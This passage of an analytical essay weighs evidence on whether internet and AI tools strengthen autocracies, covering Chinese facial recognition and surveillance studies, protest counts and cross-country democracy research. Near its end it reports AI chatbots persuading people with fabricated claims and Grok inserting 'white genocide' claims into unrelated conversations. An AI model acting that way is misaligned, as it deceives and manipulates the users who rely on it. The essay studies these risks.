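Labour for selective censorship is not very expensive. At two or three censors for every 50,000 users, a country with 10 million users would need only 400 to 600 of them. It is harder to ensure that the popular platforms obey the government. China blocked Facebook and Twitter before most of its people had come online, and its huge market could support Chinese replacements whose owners had a great deal to lose by disobeying. Nepal's government could not even make foreign companies register. Iran has promoted its own apps, but many Iranians still prefer Instagram.

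Russia has been moving from one group towards the other. Durov lost control of VK to owners close to the Kremlin in 2014, after refusing to give the security service information about Ukrainian protest groups. When the government blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022, Russians could already use VK instead. But the government has also shut down mobile internet in many regions since 2025, citing Ukrainian drones as the reason.

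Even China has resorted to a shutdown, the cruder method, where its government felt least secure. After deadly riots in July 2009, the government cut off Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people, from most of the internet for about ten months. It could sustain the shutdown because the rest of the economy stayed online. It later built an elaborate system of cameras and checkpoints in the region.

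Poorer autocracies may soon find it easier to monitor what people write. Feldstein and Joshi argue that the falling cost of running AI models is making AI monitoring tools available to states with less capacity. Language models can also classify posts by meaning far better than the keyword filters of 2013 could. But a government that can find a dangerous post on Instagram still cannot delete it unless Instagram's owner agrees. It can arrest the author, if it knows who that is, or block the service for everyone.

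## Facial recognition and predictive policing in China

To arrest someone for protesting, the police first have to identify them. Facial recognition software helps by comparing a face on camera with stored photographs, such as those on identity cards. Predictive policing software estimates who is likely to cause trouble. China has invested heavily in both, so if AI helps autocrats control their people, the effect should be visible there.

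### Buying AI after unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best direct evidence of an autocracy gaining from AI. It links records of unrest in China to records of police purchases. The researchers found 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. The incidents include protests, public demands and threats, such as the threat of a boycott.

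They also searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from any of 7,837 Chinese companies that produce facial recognition AI. In one contract from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

The study compares prefectures (usually a city and the surrounding area) by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, the police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition AI in the next quarter. Their purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so they seem to have been responding to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

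Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used the weather as a natural experiment, since it affects how easily people can protest and the police can respond. A storm cannot prevent a protest that nobody was planning, and weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so they combined it with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. A statistical procedure then picked the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Several of the most useful involved thunder.

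Unrest caused partly by the weather also led to more purchases, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on how the procedure randomly divides the data. Across 100 divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison.

### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

Beraja and colleagues tested whether earlier police purchases of AI weakened the link between weather and unrest. Comparing unrest in prefectures with a lot of AI and prefectures with little would be misleading, because the police buy AI where there is unrest.

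Suppose favourable weather leads to four extra incidents of unrest in a prefecture that has bought an average amount of AI. If the same weather leads to only three in a prefecture that has bought more, the AI may have prevented the fourth. This comparison works even if one prefecture usually has more unrest than the other, as long as nothing else makes the prefecture with more AI less sensitive to the weather.

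The weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition AI. A similar increase in AI and cameras together reduced the effect by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, perhaps because footage is of little use if nobody has time to search it.

AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, which makes it less likely that prefectures with modern or efficient governments simply had calmer populations. Unrest was also no less sensitive to the weather in prefectures that had seen more of it in the previous quarter.

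The evidence that purchases reduce unrest is still weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. In the simplest version of the test, the effect of AI alone is borderline significant statistically, although it is clearer after adjusting for population. The purchases, unlike the weather, were also under police control, and a police force that buys facial recognition might also recruit informants or put pressure on local reporters. If reporters kept quiet, GDELT would record less unrest even if just as much took place. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which probably attract different amounts of censorship, but this does not fully rule out underreporting as an explanation.

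A one-quarter drop in the weather's effect on unrest also does not mean that unrest fell by a quarter. Beraja and colleagues conclude only that AI provides part of the state's power to coerce people, and they say they do not believe China's political stability rests mainly on AI, at least not yet.

### What the companies gained

The same study addresses Harari's prediction that pooling data will help autocracies lead in AI. It followed companies that won their first contract from a security agency in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years, these companies had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers such as shops. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before winning the contracts.

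One likely reason is that a police contract gives a company access to huge amounts of video and personal data, which it can use to develop products for other customers. Companies whose first contract came from another public body in the same places generally gained less. Companies with police contracts were also more likely to start exporting, though few did.

In this industry, China's rulers seem to have avoided the dictator's dilemma, because the technology that helped them control people also helped companies grow. But facial recognition is unusual because the police want to buy it. The study did not establish whether the industry's growth drew talent and money away from other kinds of research. It also counts registered products, which may differ greatly in quality.

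The benefit does not depend on repression, because police contracts that followed quiet periods also led companies to produce more commercial software, though perhaps slightly less than contracts that followed unrest. Democratic governments can stimulate innovation in the same way, and Beraja and colleagues mention the American military research that led to the internet. Their results show that an autocracy can innovate while repressing people, but not that it innovates more than a democracy would.

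### From benefits to arrests

If surveillance works, it may also change how a government treats people who never protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that autocrats provide welfare partly because they do not know who their most determined opponents are.

A county might have 1,000 discontented residents, 20 of whom are willing to organise a protest. If the police cannot identify those 20, the government may improve pensions and clinics for everyone so that the other 980 have less reason to join. If surveillance identifies them, arresting them costs less, and the rest of the county loses those improvements. In Xu's theory, better information therefore makes citizens worse off, although a ruler could also use it to address their complaints.

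Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity card scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. Police also kept a list of people who might threaten stability. If someone on the list with a complaint against local officials booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

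About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared changes in county budgets in the two groups. Depending on the method, spending on the police, prosecutors and courts rose by 4 to 12 per cent more in the counties with completed systems. In a separate comparison of budgets, these counties spent about 29 million yuan more on security and 31 million less on welfare than they would have without the system. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere.

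The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Each of these counties then had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, a large increase given that the average county had 0.13. The number of hospital beds also grew more slowly there, but the cameras had no clear effect on the number of welfare centres or schoolchildren. By 2017 the pilot counties had no more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police might already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents might have learned to hide. Other counties may also have caught up by installing their own cameras.

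The prefectures that finished the first phase early may have had more ambitious police, who would have won larger budgets anyway. Security spending followed similar trends in these prefectures and the others before 2006, which makes this less likely, but the budget data end in 2007. The prisoner data come from human rights groups' lists, which are certainly incomplete.

Most of this surveillance also predates modern facial recognition, so Xu's study shows what databases and cameras can do for an autocrat without much AI. The police list contained people the authorities already suspected, and finding unknown opponents is much harder.

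### Ten thousand false alarms

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that predictive policing forces autocrats into a "calibration dilemma". Prediction software gives each person a risk score, and someone must decide how high it must be before the police act. If the threshold is low, the police will harass many harmless people, who may turn against the government. If it is high, they will miss real opponents.

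Identifying opponents accurately is hardest when they are rare. In a city of one million people with 100 protest organisers, a detector might catch 99 per cent of the organisers and wrongly flag 1 per cent of everyone else. It would then flag 99 organisers and 9,999 of the other 999,900 people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be organisers.

The table compares this detector with three hypothetical alternatives.

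| Detector | Organisers flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 99 per cent, wrongly flags 1 per cent | 99 | 9,999 |
| Higher threshold: catches 60 per cent, wrongly flags 0.1 per cent | 60 | 1,000 |
| Better software: catches 99 per cent, wrongly flags 0.01 per cent | 99 | 100 |
| Original, used only on a list of 10,000 suspects that includes 80 organisers | 79 | 99 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets 40 organisers escape. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that more data or better engineering will not remove this dilemma. They are right in the sense that any imperfect detector makes some errors, but better software can reduce both kinds of error at once. Starting with a list of suspects, as the Golden Shield Project did, can also reduce both, though it misses organisers whom nobody suspects.

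How much a false alarm harms the government also depends on what the police do next. Arresting 9,999 innocent people in one city could start a revolt, but the police could check each person's records first. At an hour per person, five officers could check all 10,098 people flagged by the original detector in about a year. Watching a city of this size as closely as the Stasi watched East Germany would take more than 16,000 officers and informants. A detector can therefore save an autocrat a great deal of labour even if about 99 of every 100 people it flags are innocent.

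Some governments will also accept many errors. In Xinjiang, the authorities gave Uyghurs risk scores based partly on biometric data and phone tracking, and detained hundreds of thousands of people. A government may fear a backlash much less when its victims belong to a minority with little support in the rest of the country.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give better reasons to doubt that engineering will solve the problem. Serious threats are rare, so software has few examples to learn from. People wear masks, use coded language or move to private chats when they know the state is watching. Local officials have reason to manipulate the data because the central government judges them by how stable their area is.

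*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023) points out that preference falsification adds to the difficulty. If opponents and supporters post the same patriotic slogans, collecting more posts will not help tell them apart. Cameras and phone records avoid part of this problem because they show where people went, whatever they say in public.

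Some future protesters may be impossible to detect in advance. Someone with a high threshold in Granovetter's model may have no plan to protest until the day of the protest, so even perfect access to their earlier messages would reveal no such plan.

Identifying people who have already protested is easier, but also prone to error. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons, a search of the 30 million faces that the Heilongjiang contract required will return about 30 wrong people. But the police can usually narrow these down by checking whose phone was near the protest.

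### The White Paper protests

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. China still had its "zero-COVID" policy of strict lockdowns, and many people believed the restrictions had stopped residents from escaping. Over the next few days crowds gathered in cities across the country. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper to protest censorship without giving the authorities any words to object to. Some called for President Xi Jinping to resign.

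The police soon detained protesters. By 2 December, Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China Must End Reprisals against Protestors, Investigate Urumqi Fire, Free Detainees* (2022) had warned that the detainees were at risk of torture and enforced disappearance. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of COVID controls yet.

Anastasopoulos and Lian use this reversal as an example of what they call "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control, provokes a backlash and then suddenly loosens control. But zero-COVID is a poor example of the calibration dilemma. The lockdowns confined people because of the risk of infection, regardless of their politics, so better software for identifying dissidents would not have spared them. The government relaxed its health rules, but there is little sign that it relaxed its political surveillance. The economic cost of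 the lockdowns would have given it reason to change course even without the protests.

They also cite rules that since March 2022 have required large Chinese platforms to register their recommendation algorithms and report major changes. The rules show that the central government wants to control how such systems work, but not that it keeps setting the threshold wrongly.

The protests are better evidence that surveillance cannot prevent every mass protest. Lockdowns had given people across China the same grievance, and the fire gave them a reason to act at the same moment, so crowds could form without organisers for the police to arrest in advance. Cameras were more useful to the police afterwards, and fear of identification may help explain why the protests did not continue. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this fear the "panopticon bluff" when people overestimate what surveillance can detect,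 but it still helps a ruler if it keeps people at home.

### Counting protests

Many smaller protests have taken place since then. The best public record is the *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), a database run by Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy. Its researchers collect cases from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, and concentrate on collective action in public places.

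Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* lists 5,343 events in 2025, 44 per cent more than the 3,704 in 2024. In the last quarter of 2025, workers led 54 per cent of them and property owners 22 per cent. Protests over unpaid wages are particularly common before the Lunar New Year, and there were 60 per cent more of them before the 2026 holiday than a year earlier.

The counts then fell. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) lists 846 events from April to June, 45 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. The Taiwanese news article *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026) reports that the figure for July to September was 948, a fall of 33 per cent.

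Freedom House thinks censorship explains much of this decline. On 12 February 2026 China's internet regulator told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half from March to June compared with the year before the campaign began. Even before that, two-thirds of a sample of 2,970 such posts had disappeared.

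The count for any period depends both on how many protests take place and on how likely researchers are to learn of each one. The April to June figures imply about 1,540 events a year earlier. If the campaign halved the chance of finding a protest, the same number of protests would have produced a count of about 770, so a count of 846 would mean that protests had become about 10 per cent more common. But the chance may have fallen by less than half, because people often post about the same protest many times and the Monitor has other sources. If it fell by only a quarter, the same count would mean that protests had become about 27 per cent less common.

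The increase in 2025 is uncertain for the same reason. Researchers use machine learning to help collect cases, and they might have become better at finding protests. The rise in wage protests is at least plausible, since a slowing economy left more companies unable to pay their workers.

The Monitor's data establish that protests still take place frequently and across much of the country, since censorship can only make its count too low. They do not show how many protests there would have been without surveillance. The data begin in June 2022, after the period that Beraja and colleagues studied, so they do not contradict the finding that AI reduced unrest. Protests may have increased because the economy worsened, and they might have increased more without the cameras.

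Most of these protesters also want their wages, homes or land, and are not trying to remove the government. A better test of surveillance would be whether it stops local protests from merging into a national movement, which the number of protests does not measure.

### Selling surveillance to hybrid regimes

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, Peace Research Institute Oslo, 2026) argues that AI may do more for hybrid regimes and other governments that are becoming more autocratic than for established autocracies. Coauthor Kevin Slaten leads research for the China Dissent Monitor.

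The Monitor's record of rising protest, up to 2025, has been cited as evidence that surveillance has not given China's rulers complete control. China built its surveillance system over decades, adding digital tools to a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. A government without such a network can now buy cameras, facial recognition and software as a package. Myanmar's military rulers have an obvious use for these systems, but governments in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia are also interested.

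Hybrid regimes might also benefit more because of elections. China's rulers do not have to win competitive national elections, but the governing party in a hybrid regime might turn a narrow defeat into a victory by identifying and intimidating a few hundred opposition organisers. The systems may also outlast the government that bought them. Once officials have connected cameras to a national identity database, the next government inherits both and may be reluctant to give them up.

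However, the importance of China's human network also counts against the argument. If cameras are effective in China because local officials and police can act on what they show, the same cameras may achieve much less in a country without that network. Lian (2026) similarly argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", since rulers still depend on people who may refuse to carry out their orders. Hybrid regimes also tend to have opposition politicians and journalists who can expose the misuse of surveillance.

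There is good evidence that the trade exists but little evidence of its effects. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial recognition companies. One of their sources, a list of sales covering 75 countries, includes German and Israeli sellers, so a government that wants this technology does not have to buy it from China. But neither they nor Carrozza and colleagues measured what happened to protests or elections in the countries that bought it.

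## What comparisons across countries show

To learn whether a technology makes countries more democratic, researchers have to compare whole countries. Studies of the 1990s found that better-connected countries were more democratic, while studies of later years link the internet and AI to democratic decline. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different years and countries and compare different things.

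### Email networks in 1993

Kedzie (1995), in *Democracy and Network Interconnectivity*, compared email connectivity with democracy in about 140 countries. Four networks, including the internet, carried most of the world's email. For each network, a country scored 0 if it had not joined and 1 to 4 if it had, depending on how many connection points it had per person. Kedzie compared each country's total score, out of 16, with Freedom House's ratings of its political rights and civil liberties.

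In Kedzie's data, each extra point on the scale of email connectivity was associated with a democracy rating about 5 per cent higher. Email predicted democracy better than income, schooling or life expectancy did. The link was strongest in Africa and the former Communist bloc, where many democracies were new. Kedzie took this as a sign that networks had not simply spread through countries that were already democratic.

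But governments in the Communist bloc had fallen by 1991, and the network data are from 1993. New democracies may have connected to Western networks because they had just opened up, and one year of data cannot show whether democracy or the connections came first.

Kedzie tried to solve this by using literacy and telephone lines to predict how much email each country would have, then testing whether the predicted amount went with democracy. This works only if literacy and telephones affect democracy through email alone, but people who can read can also follow a newspaper, and people with telephones can call each other to organise a protest. The same method implied that a country's income had little influence on how much email it had, which is hard to believe because Kedzie describes the equipment as expensive for people in poor countries.

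Kedzie also found that countries with more email tended to have higher national incomes, and concluded that governments could not suppress the new networks without reducing economic growth. Shultz had described this dictator's dilemma nine years earlier. Kedzie developed the argument in a 1997 dissertation for RAND, an American research institute. A short notice, *The Emergent Dictator's Dilemma* (2001), quotes the dissertation's claim that the correlation "would appear to offer new policy options for promoting democracy worldwide".

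### Comparing a country with its own past

In *The Internet and Democracy* (2009), Best and Wade still found a positive link between internet penetration and democracy from 1992 to 2002. After adjusting for region, wealth and social development, a 25 per cent increase in penetration was associated with one more point on a 14-point democracy scale.

Groshek (2010), in *A Time–Series, Multinational Analysis of Democratic Forecasts and Internet Diffusion*, studied almost the same years and reached a much less hopeful conclusion. Groshek used statistical forecasts of how democratic each country would be between 1994 and 2003. If the internet was making countries more democratic, those that went online should have turned out more democratic than forecast, but almost none did.

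Both results can be true. Suppose ten democracies go from having nobody online to having half the population online, while ten autocracies reach only 5 per cent, and no country changes its form of government. At the end, the countries with more internet access are far more democratic than the others, but comparing each country with its own past shows no change in democracy as access grew. Democracies did adopt the internet more readily than autocracies, so comparing each country with its own past is the better guide to the internet's effects.

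### Autocracies that went online

Rød and Weidmann, in *Empowering activists or autocrats?* (2015), avoided part of this problem by studying only autocracies. They followed just over 80 of them from 1993 to 2010 and first asked which ones expanded internet access. If rulers saw the internet as a threat, those who censored the press most should have been the slowest to expand access.

Internet use grew slightly faster in countries with more press censorship. When a country's press censorship was ten points higher on a 100-point scale, the share of its people online a year later was about 0.3 percentage points higher. The difference is small, but on average only about 5 per cent of people in these countries were online. More internet access did not lead to more press censorship later, which makes it less likely that internet access caused the censorship.

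Rød and Weidmann think that these rulers expected to control the new medium. State companies often provided the connections and could see who was reading what. The first people online tended to be educated city dwellers, the group most likely to produce opposition leaders, so a ruler could learn a lot by monitoring a small number of users. The Saudi government, a heavy censor, let 15 million people go online and faced no serious threat. The dictator's dilemma seems to have troubled such rulers less than Kedzie expected.

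The study then tested whether internet access made a move towards democracy more or less likely. It found no clear effect, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. They are consistent with a ten-point increase in access lowering the odds of such a move by 39 per cent or raising them by the same percentage.

Rød and Weidmann also counted changes of regime between 2006 and 2010, after social media had begun to spread:

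| Internet access in the autocracy | Moves towards democracy | Moves towards autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 11, in 9 countries | 0 |
| Above the median | 7, in 5 countries | 8, in 6 countries |

The two groups differed in more than access, so these numbers are weaker evidence against liberation technology than they look. The countries with little access included Guinea, Togo and Myanmar, which were poor and had weak or military governments. In the full data, the odds of a move towards democracy were about six times as high under military rule as under a ruling party. The table also leaves out coups against elected governments, because the study covers only countries that were already autocracies. Mauritania, for example, appears three times as moving towards democracy, but the table omits the army's overthrow of an elected president there in 2008.

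The internet may still have made life harder for autocrats. *From the web to the streets* (2017) found that internet use was associated with more protest in autocracies but not in democracies, where information already flowed fairly freely. This agrees with the evidence from African mobile networks and from VK in Russia. It is also consistent with the findings of Rød and Weidmann, who measured regime change rather than protest and whose data end just before the Arab uprisings.

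### Democracies that went online

*The Weaponization of Information Technologies and Democratic Resilience* (Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider, 2024) followed 97 democracies from 1992 to 2021. It used ratings from V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that asks experts to judge each country's institutions. It counted a country as backsliding if its electoral democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.1 over several years.

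An increase of one standard deviation in internet access almost doubled the odds of backsliding. That would raise a democracy's 5 per cent chance of backsliding to about 9.5 per cent. The model's estimated chance of backsliding was close to zero in countries where hardly anyone was online and about 20 per cent where everyone was.

Beacham and colleagues blame this partly on elected leaders who reject democratic rules, such as by denying that their opponents are legitimate. Simple messages that provoke anger or fear spread well online, which helps these leaders more than their rivals. Their supporters can also dismiss a scandal by finding a friendlier source. As the two camps come to see each other as enemies, voters become more willing to forgive their own side for packing a court or closing a newspaper.

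The data offer some support for this. Internet access was associated with greater polarisation where governing parties had little commitment to democratic norms, but not where they respected them. India is the paper's main example. The share of Indians online rose from 4 per cent in 2007 to almost half in 2022, while polarisation increased and the quality of democracy fell under the Hindu nationalist government that took office in 2014. Beacham and colleagues accept that this does not prove the internet was responsible.

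Other evidence fits less well. Guriev and colleagues found that populists in office, like other incumbents, lost votes as 3G spread. Beacham and colleagues also describe how groups close to Hungary's ruling party used social media influencers to reach young voters. Two years later that party lost to a challenger who had become famous through YouTube. An open internet may help an incumbent weaken the courts and the press but still cause them to lose the next election.

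The statistical evidence has a further weakness. To separate cause from correlation, the study predicted each country's internet access from earlier access in other countries, giving the nearest ones the most weight. This assumes that access in nearby countries affects a country's democracy only by increasing its own access. But politicians also copy successful populists in neighboring countries, and an economic crisis can hit a whole region at once.

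The study does fill one gap left by Rød and Weidmann. It also tested whether internet access made democracies more likely to improve, and found that it made them less likely to. The estimated harm was smaller in countries with a longer record of democracy, as one would expect if older institutions are harder to dismantle.

A much larger body of research suggests that digital media affect democracies and autocracies differently. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) reviewed 496 studies in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy*. The effects they considered good for democracy, such as more political participation and better access to news, appeared often in autocracies and new democracies. Harmful effects, such as lower trust, more populism and more polarisation, were more pronounced in established democracies.

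This pattern suggests an advantage for democracies if participation threatens autocrats, but an advantage for autocracies if they can survive protests more easily than democracies can survive distrust. The review does not show which is right, because it classified the direction of effects on citizens and did not measure how long governments lasted.

Hybrid regimes and countries that have begun to reform may respond differently again. Ohio State University's *Internet Use Promotes Democracy Best In Countries That Are Already Partially Free* describes a study in which internet use increased support for democracy most in countries that already had some political freedom. The researchers concluded that the internet reinforces political change already under way.

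### How the period changes the answer

The studies so far differ in almost everything except the question:

| Study | Years | Countries | What went with wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kedzie | 1993 | About 140, all types | More democracy |
| Best and Wade | 1992–2002 | All types | More democracy |
| Groshek | 1994–2003 | All types | Almost no gain over forecasts |
| Rød and Weidmann | 1993–2010 | Autocracies | No clear change |
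| Beacham and colleagues | 1992–2021 | Democracies | More backsliding |

The results depend on which countries are compared, because democracy has little room to increase in an established democracy or decrease in a complete autocracy. They also depend on the years covered, because internet access has risen almost everywhere in almost every year, while democracy first spread and then declined.

Suppose that in every country the share of people online rises by 3 percentage points a year, from zero in 1990 to 90 per cent in 2020. Suppose too that, for reasons unrelated to the internet, the average democracy score rises by one point a year until 2010 and then falls by one point a year. The internet will appear to help democracy in data from 1990 to 2010, to harm it in data from 2010 to 2020, and to have no relationship with it in data from 2000 to 2020.

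To separate the internet's effects from changes that affected all countries equally, researchers can compare countries that went online quickly with countries that went online slowly during the same years. Events that hit some countries harder can still distort the comparison, and a country that builds networks quickly is probably changing in other ways too.

The technology also changed. In 1993 a person with an email account was likely to be a scientist or a student, and few police forces could monitor email. By 2021 most people in most democracies were online, politicians employed specialists to reach them, and autocracies had twenty years of experience with filtering and surveillance. The early studies may have been right about email even if their findings don't hold for later technologies.

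### AI and the state's records

Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) report in *Why does AI hinder democratization?* that advances in AI and communication technology held back democracy in many countries over the previous ten years. They explain this with a model of which side gains more from the same tools.

Governments and citizens' groups can both use AI, but it is more useful to whoever has more data, a relationship economists call complementarity. The government usually has much more, because it keeps tax, health, police and identity records. Assuming this, Chu and colleagues prove that progress in AI gives rulers more control over civil society in autocracies and fragile democracies.

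In a simplified example, the government and citizens' groups start with 10 units of power each, and AI increases each side's power by the quality of the software multiplied by the units of data that side holds. The government has 5 units of data and the groups have 1. When the quality of the software rises from 0 to 2, the government's power grows to 20, but the groups' power grows only to 12. If a law limits the government to using 1 unit of its data, both sides end up with 12.

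The economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) uses a framework from *The Narrow Corridor*, his 2019 book with James Robinson, in which liberty survives only while the state and society are both strong and neither gets far ahead of the other. A fragile democracy is near the edge of this corridor, so a modest shift in that balance can push it out. Acemoglu worries about what the current direction of AI means for democracy but thinks people could develop it in less repressive ways.

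The model depends on governments having the better data, and this varies a great deal. Officials may have falsified the records, as they have long done in autocracies. In many poor countries, Meta probably knows more about people's friends and opinions than the government does. Citizens can also use official data once it is public, as Brazil's activists did with politicians' expense claims. The model is most convincing for a state like China, where the government has accurate records and companies must share their data with it.

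The evidence that AI has already done this damage is weaker than the theory. Governments may buy AI because democracy is failing. If so, AI and democratic decline would be correlated even if AI didn't contribute to the decline. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) says that countries are more likely to import surveillance AI after their institutions have eroded, and more likely to buy it after unrest, as the police did in *AI-tocracy*.

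Many other things changed in the same decade. The pandemic gave governments emergency powers, China became a more important lender and trading partner for autocrats, and populist parties grew in rich and poor countries. Soldiers seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023, but AI doesn't explain those coups because all three countries have little of it.

Combining AI with older communication technology also makes the result hard to interpret. Text messages helped Africans protest and 3G reduced support for governments, whereas facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest in China. A single measure of all these technologies could hide opposite effects. Generative AI was also not yet widely used for most of the ten years before 2025, so the finding provides little evidence about chatbots.

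### Ten years or twenty-five

Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright published the most quoted figures on autocratic survival in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. According to Democracy Digest, they found that the typical dictatorship lasted about 10 years in the period from 1946 to 2000 and nearly 25 years in the period since. They argue that autocrats have used digital tools to counter mass protest, which has become the main threat to their rule.

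The average can rise this much without any dictator becoming more secure. If nine fragile dictatorships last 5 years each and three solid ones last 25, the average is (9 × 5 + 3 × 25) / 12 = 10 years. If the fragile ones then become democracies and no new dictatorships appear, the average for the remaining three is 25 years, even though they are no more secure than before.

Something like this did happen. Many of the short-lived dictatorships of the Cold War were military regimes, and many of these gave way to elected governments in the 1980s and early 1990s. The dictatorships that survived into the internet age were disproportionately monarchies and states with a strong ruling party.

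Counting how many dictatorships fall each year would not solve the problem. If a fragile regime has a 20 per cent chance of falling in any year and a solid one 4 per cent, the average risk for the original twelve is 16 per cent. Once only the solid ones are left, the average drops to 4 per cent, even if technology has no effect. A fair test needs to compare dictatorships of the same type, age and wealth, with and without digital tools.

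The dates are also a problem, because part of the rise reflects survival that digital technology cannot explain. A dictatorship that had lasted 25 years when the figures appeared in 2020 must have begun by 1995, before most people had heard of the internet. One that fell in 2005 after 25 years had spent 20 of them in the period meant to represent life without digital tools.

Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright have more direct evidence about protest. Between 2000 and 2017, 60 per cent of dictatorships faced at least one anti-government protest of 50 people or more, and dictatorships that used digital repression had a lower risk of protest. This is also a correlation. Secure, well-organised states may find it easier to run a censorship system, which would make digital repression look more effective than it is. But if governments adopt digital repression because they expect unrest, the comparison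 could understate its effect.

### Repression scores and counts of regimes

Feldstein and Joshi report a widespread rise in digital repression. The average score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and the number of countries above the average grew from 86 to 91. Scores rose in China, Russia, North Korea, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, but also in countries that had previously practiced little digital repression, including the United States, Argentina and Italy.

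Feldstein and Joshi believe that AI is a big factor because it lets security forces search messages, bank records and drone footage much faster than people could. The scores alone cannot confirm this, since they also cover internet shutdowns and older kinds of censorship, which do not require AI. And they measure what governments do to people online, not whether it keeps those governments in power. An 88-day internet shutdown could raise Iran's score without making its government any more secure.

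V-Dem now counts 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, according to George and Klaus (2026) in *AI and Democracy: Mapping the Intersections*. V-Dem's autocracies include many hybrid regimes, and democracies would be ahead if its experts had rated two borderline autocracies more favorably.

Those judgements are disputed. Beacham and colleagues discuss Little and Meng's (2023) argument that experts may have become more pessimistic, which would exaggerate the global decline in democracy. Measures that rely less on opinion, such as whether incumbents lose elections, are less likely to have this bias, but they can miss the gradual weakening of courts and newspapers. Beacham and colleagues got similar results with a simpler division of countries into democracies and autocracies, so their finding does not rest on V-Dem's ratings alone.

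The count also doesn't explain why countries moved between democracy and autocracy. Democratic backsliding had become more common well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so generative AI cannot have started it, though it may affect countries that are now near the boundary between the two.

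## Generative AI as a tool of persuasion and censorship

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It came into wide use too recently for comparisons between countries to show its effect on regimes. The evidence so far comes from experiments on people and tests of the software. Most of this evidence concerns chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text.

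A single company or government can influence what millions of people hear through a chatbot, as it can through radio. Unlike a broadcast, a chatbot can also answer questions and respond to objections, as West Germans could when they visited the East. But unlike VK, it does not introduce its users to one another. The evidence from earlier media on persuasion and censorship therefore applies to chatbots more readily than the evidence on coordination.

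### AI against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds better than skilled humans. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a chatbot for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a bot about a non-political topic.

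All the human persuaders except the ordinary members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced | AI's lead over them |
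|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

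The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. So a ruler with a bad record could still make a persuasive case.

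Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 points could be due to chance.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In everyday life nobody pays people to sit through a political argument, but a company could slip its message into chatbot conversations about other things. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about subjects such as baseball. Users soon noticed, but they might have missed a subtler attempt.

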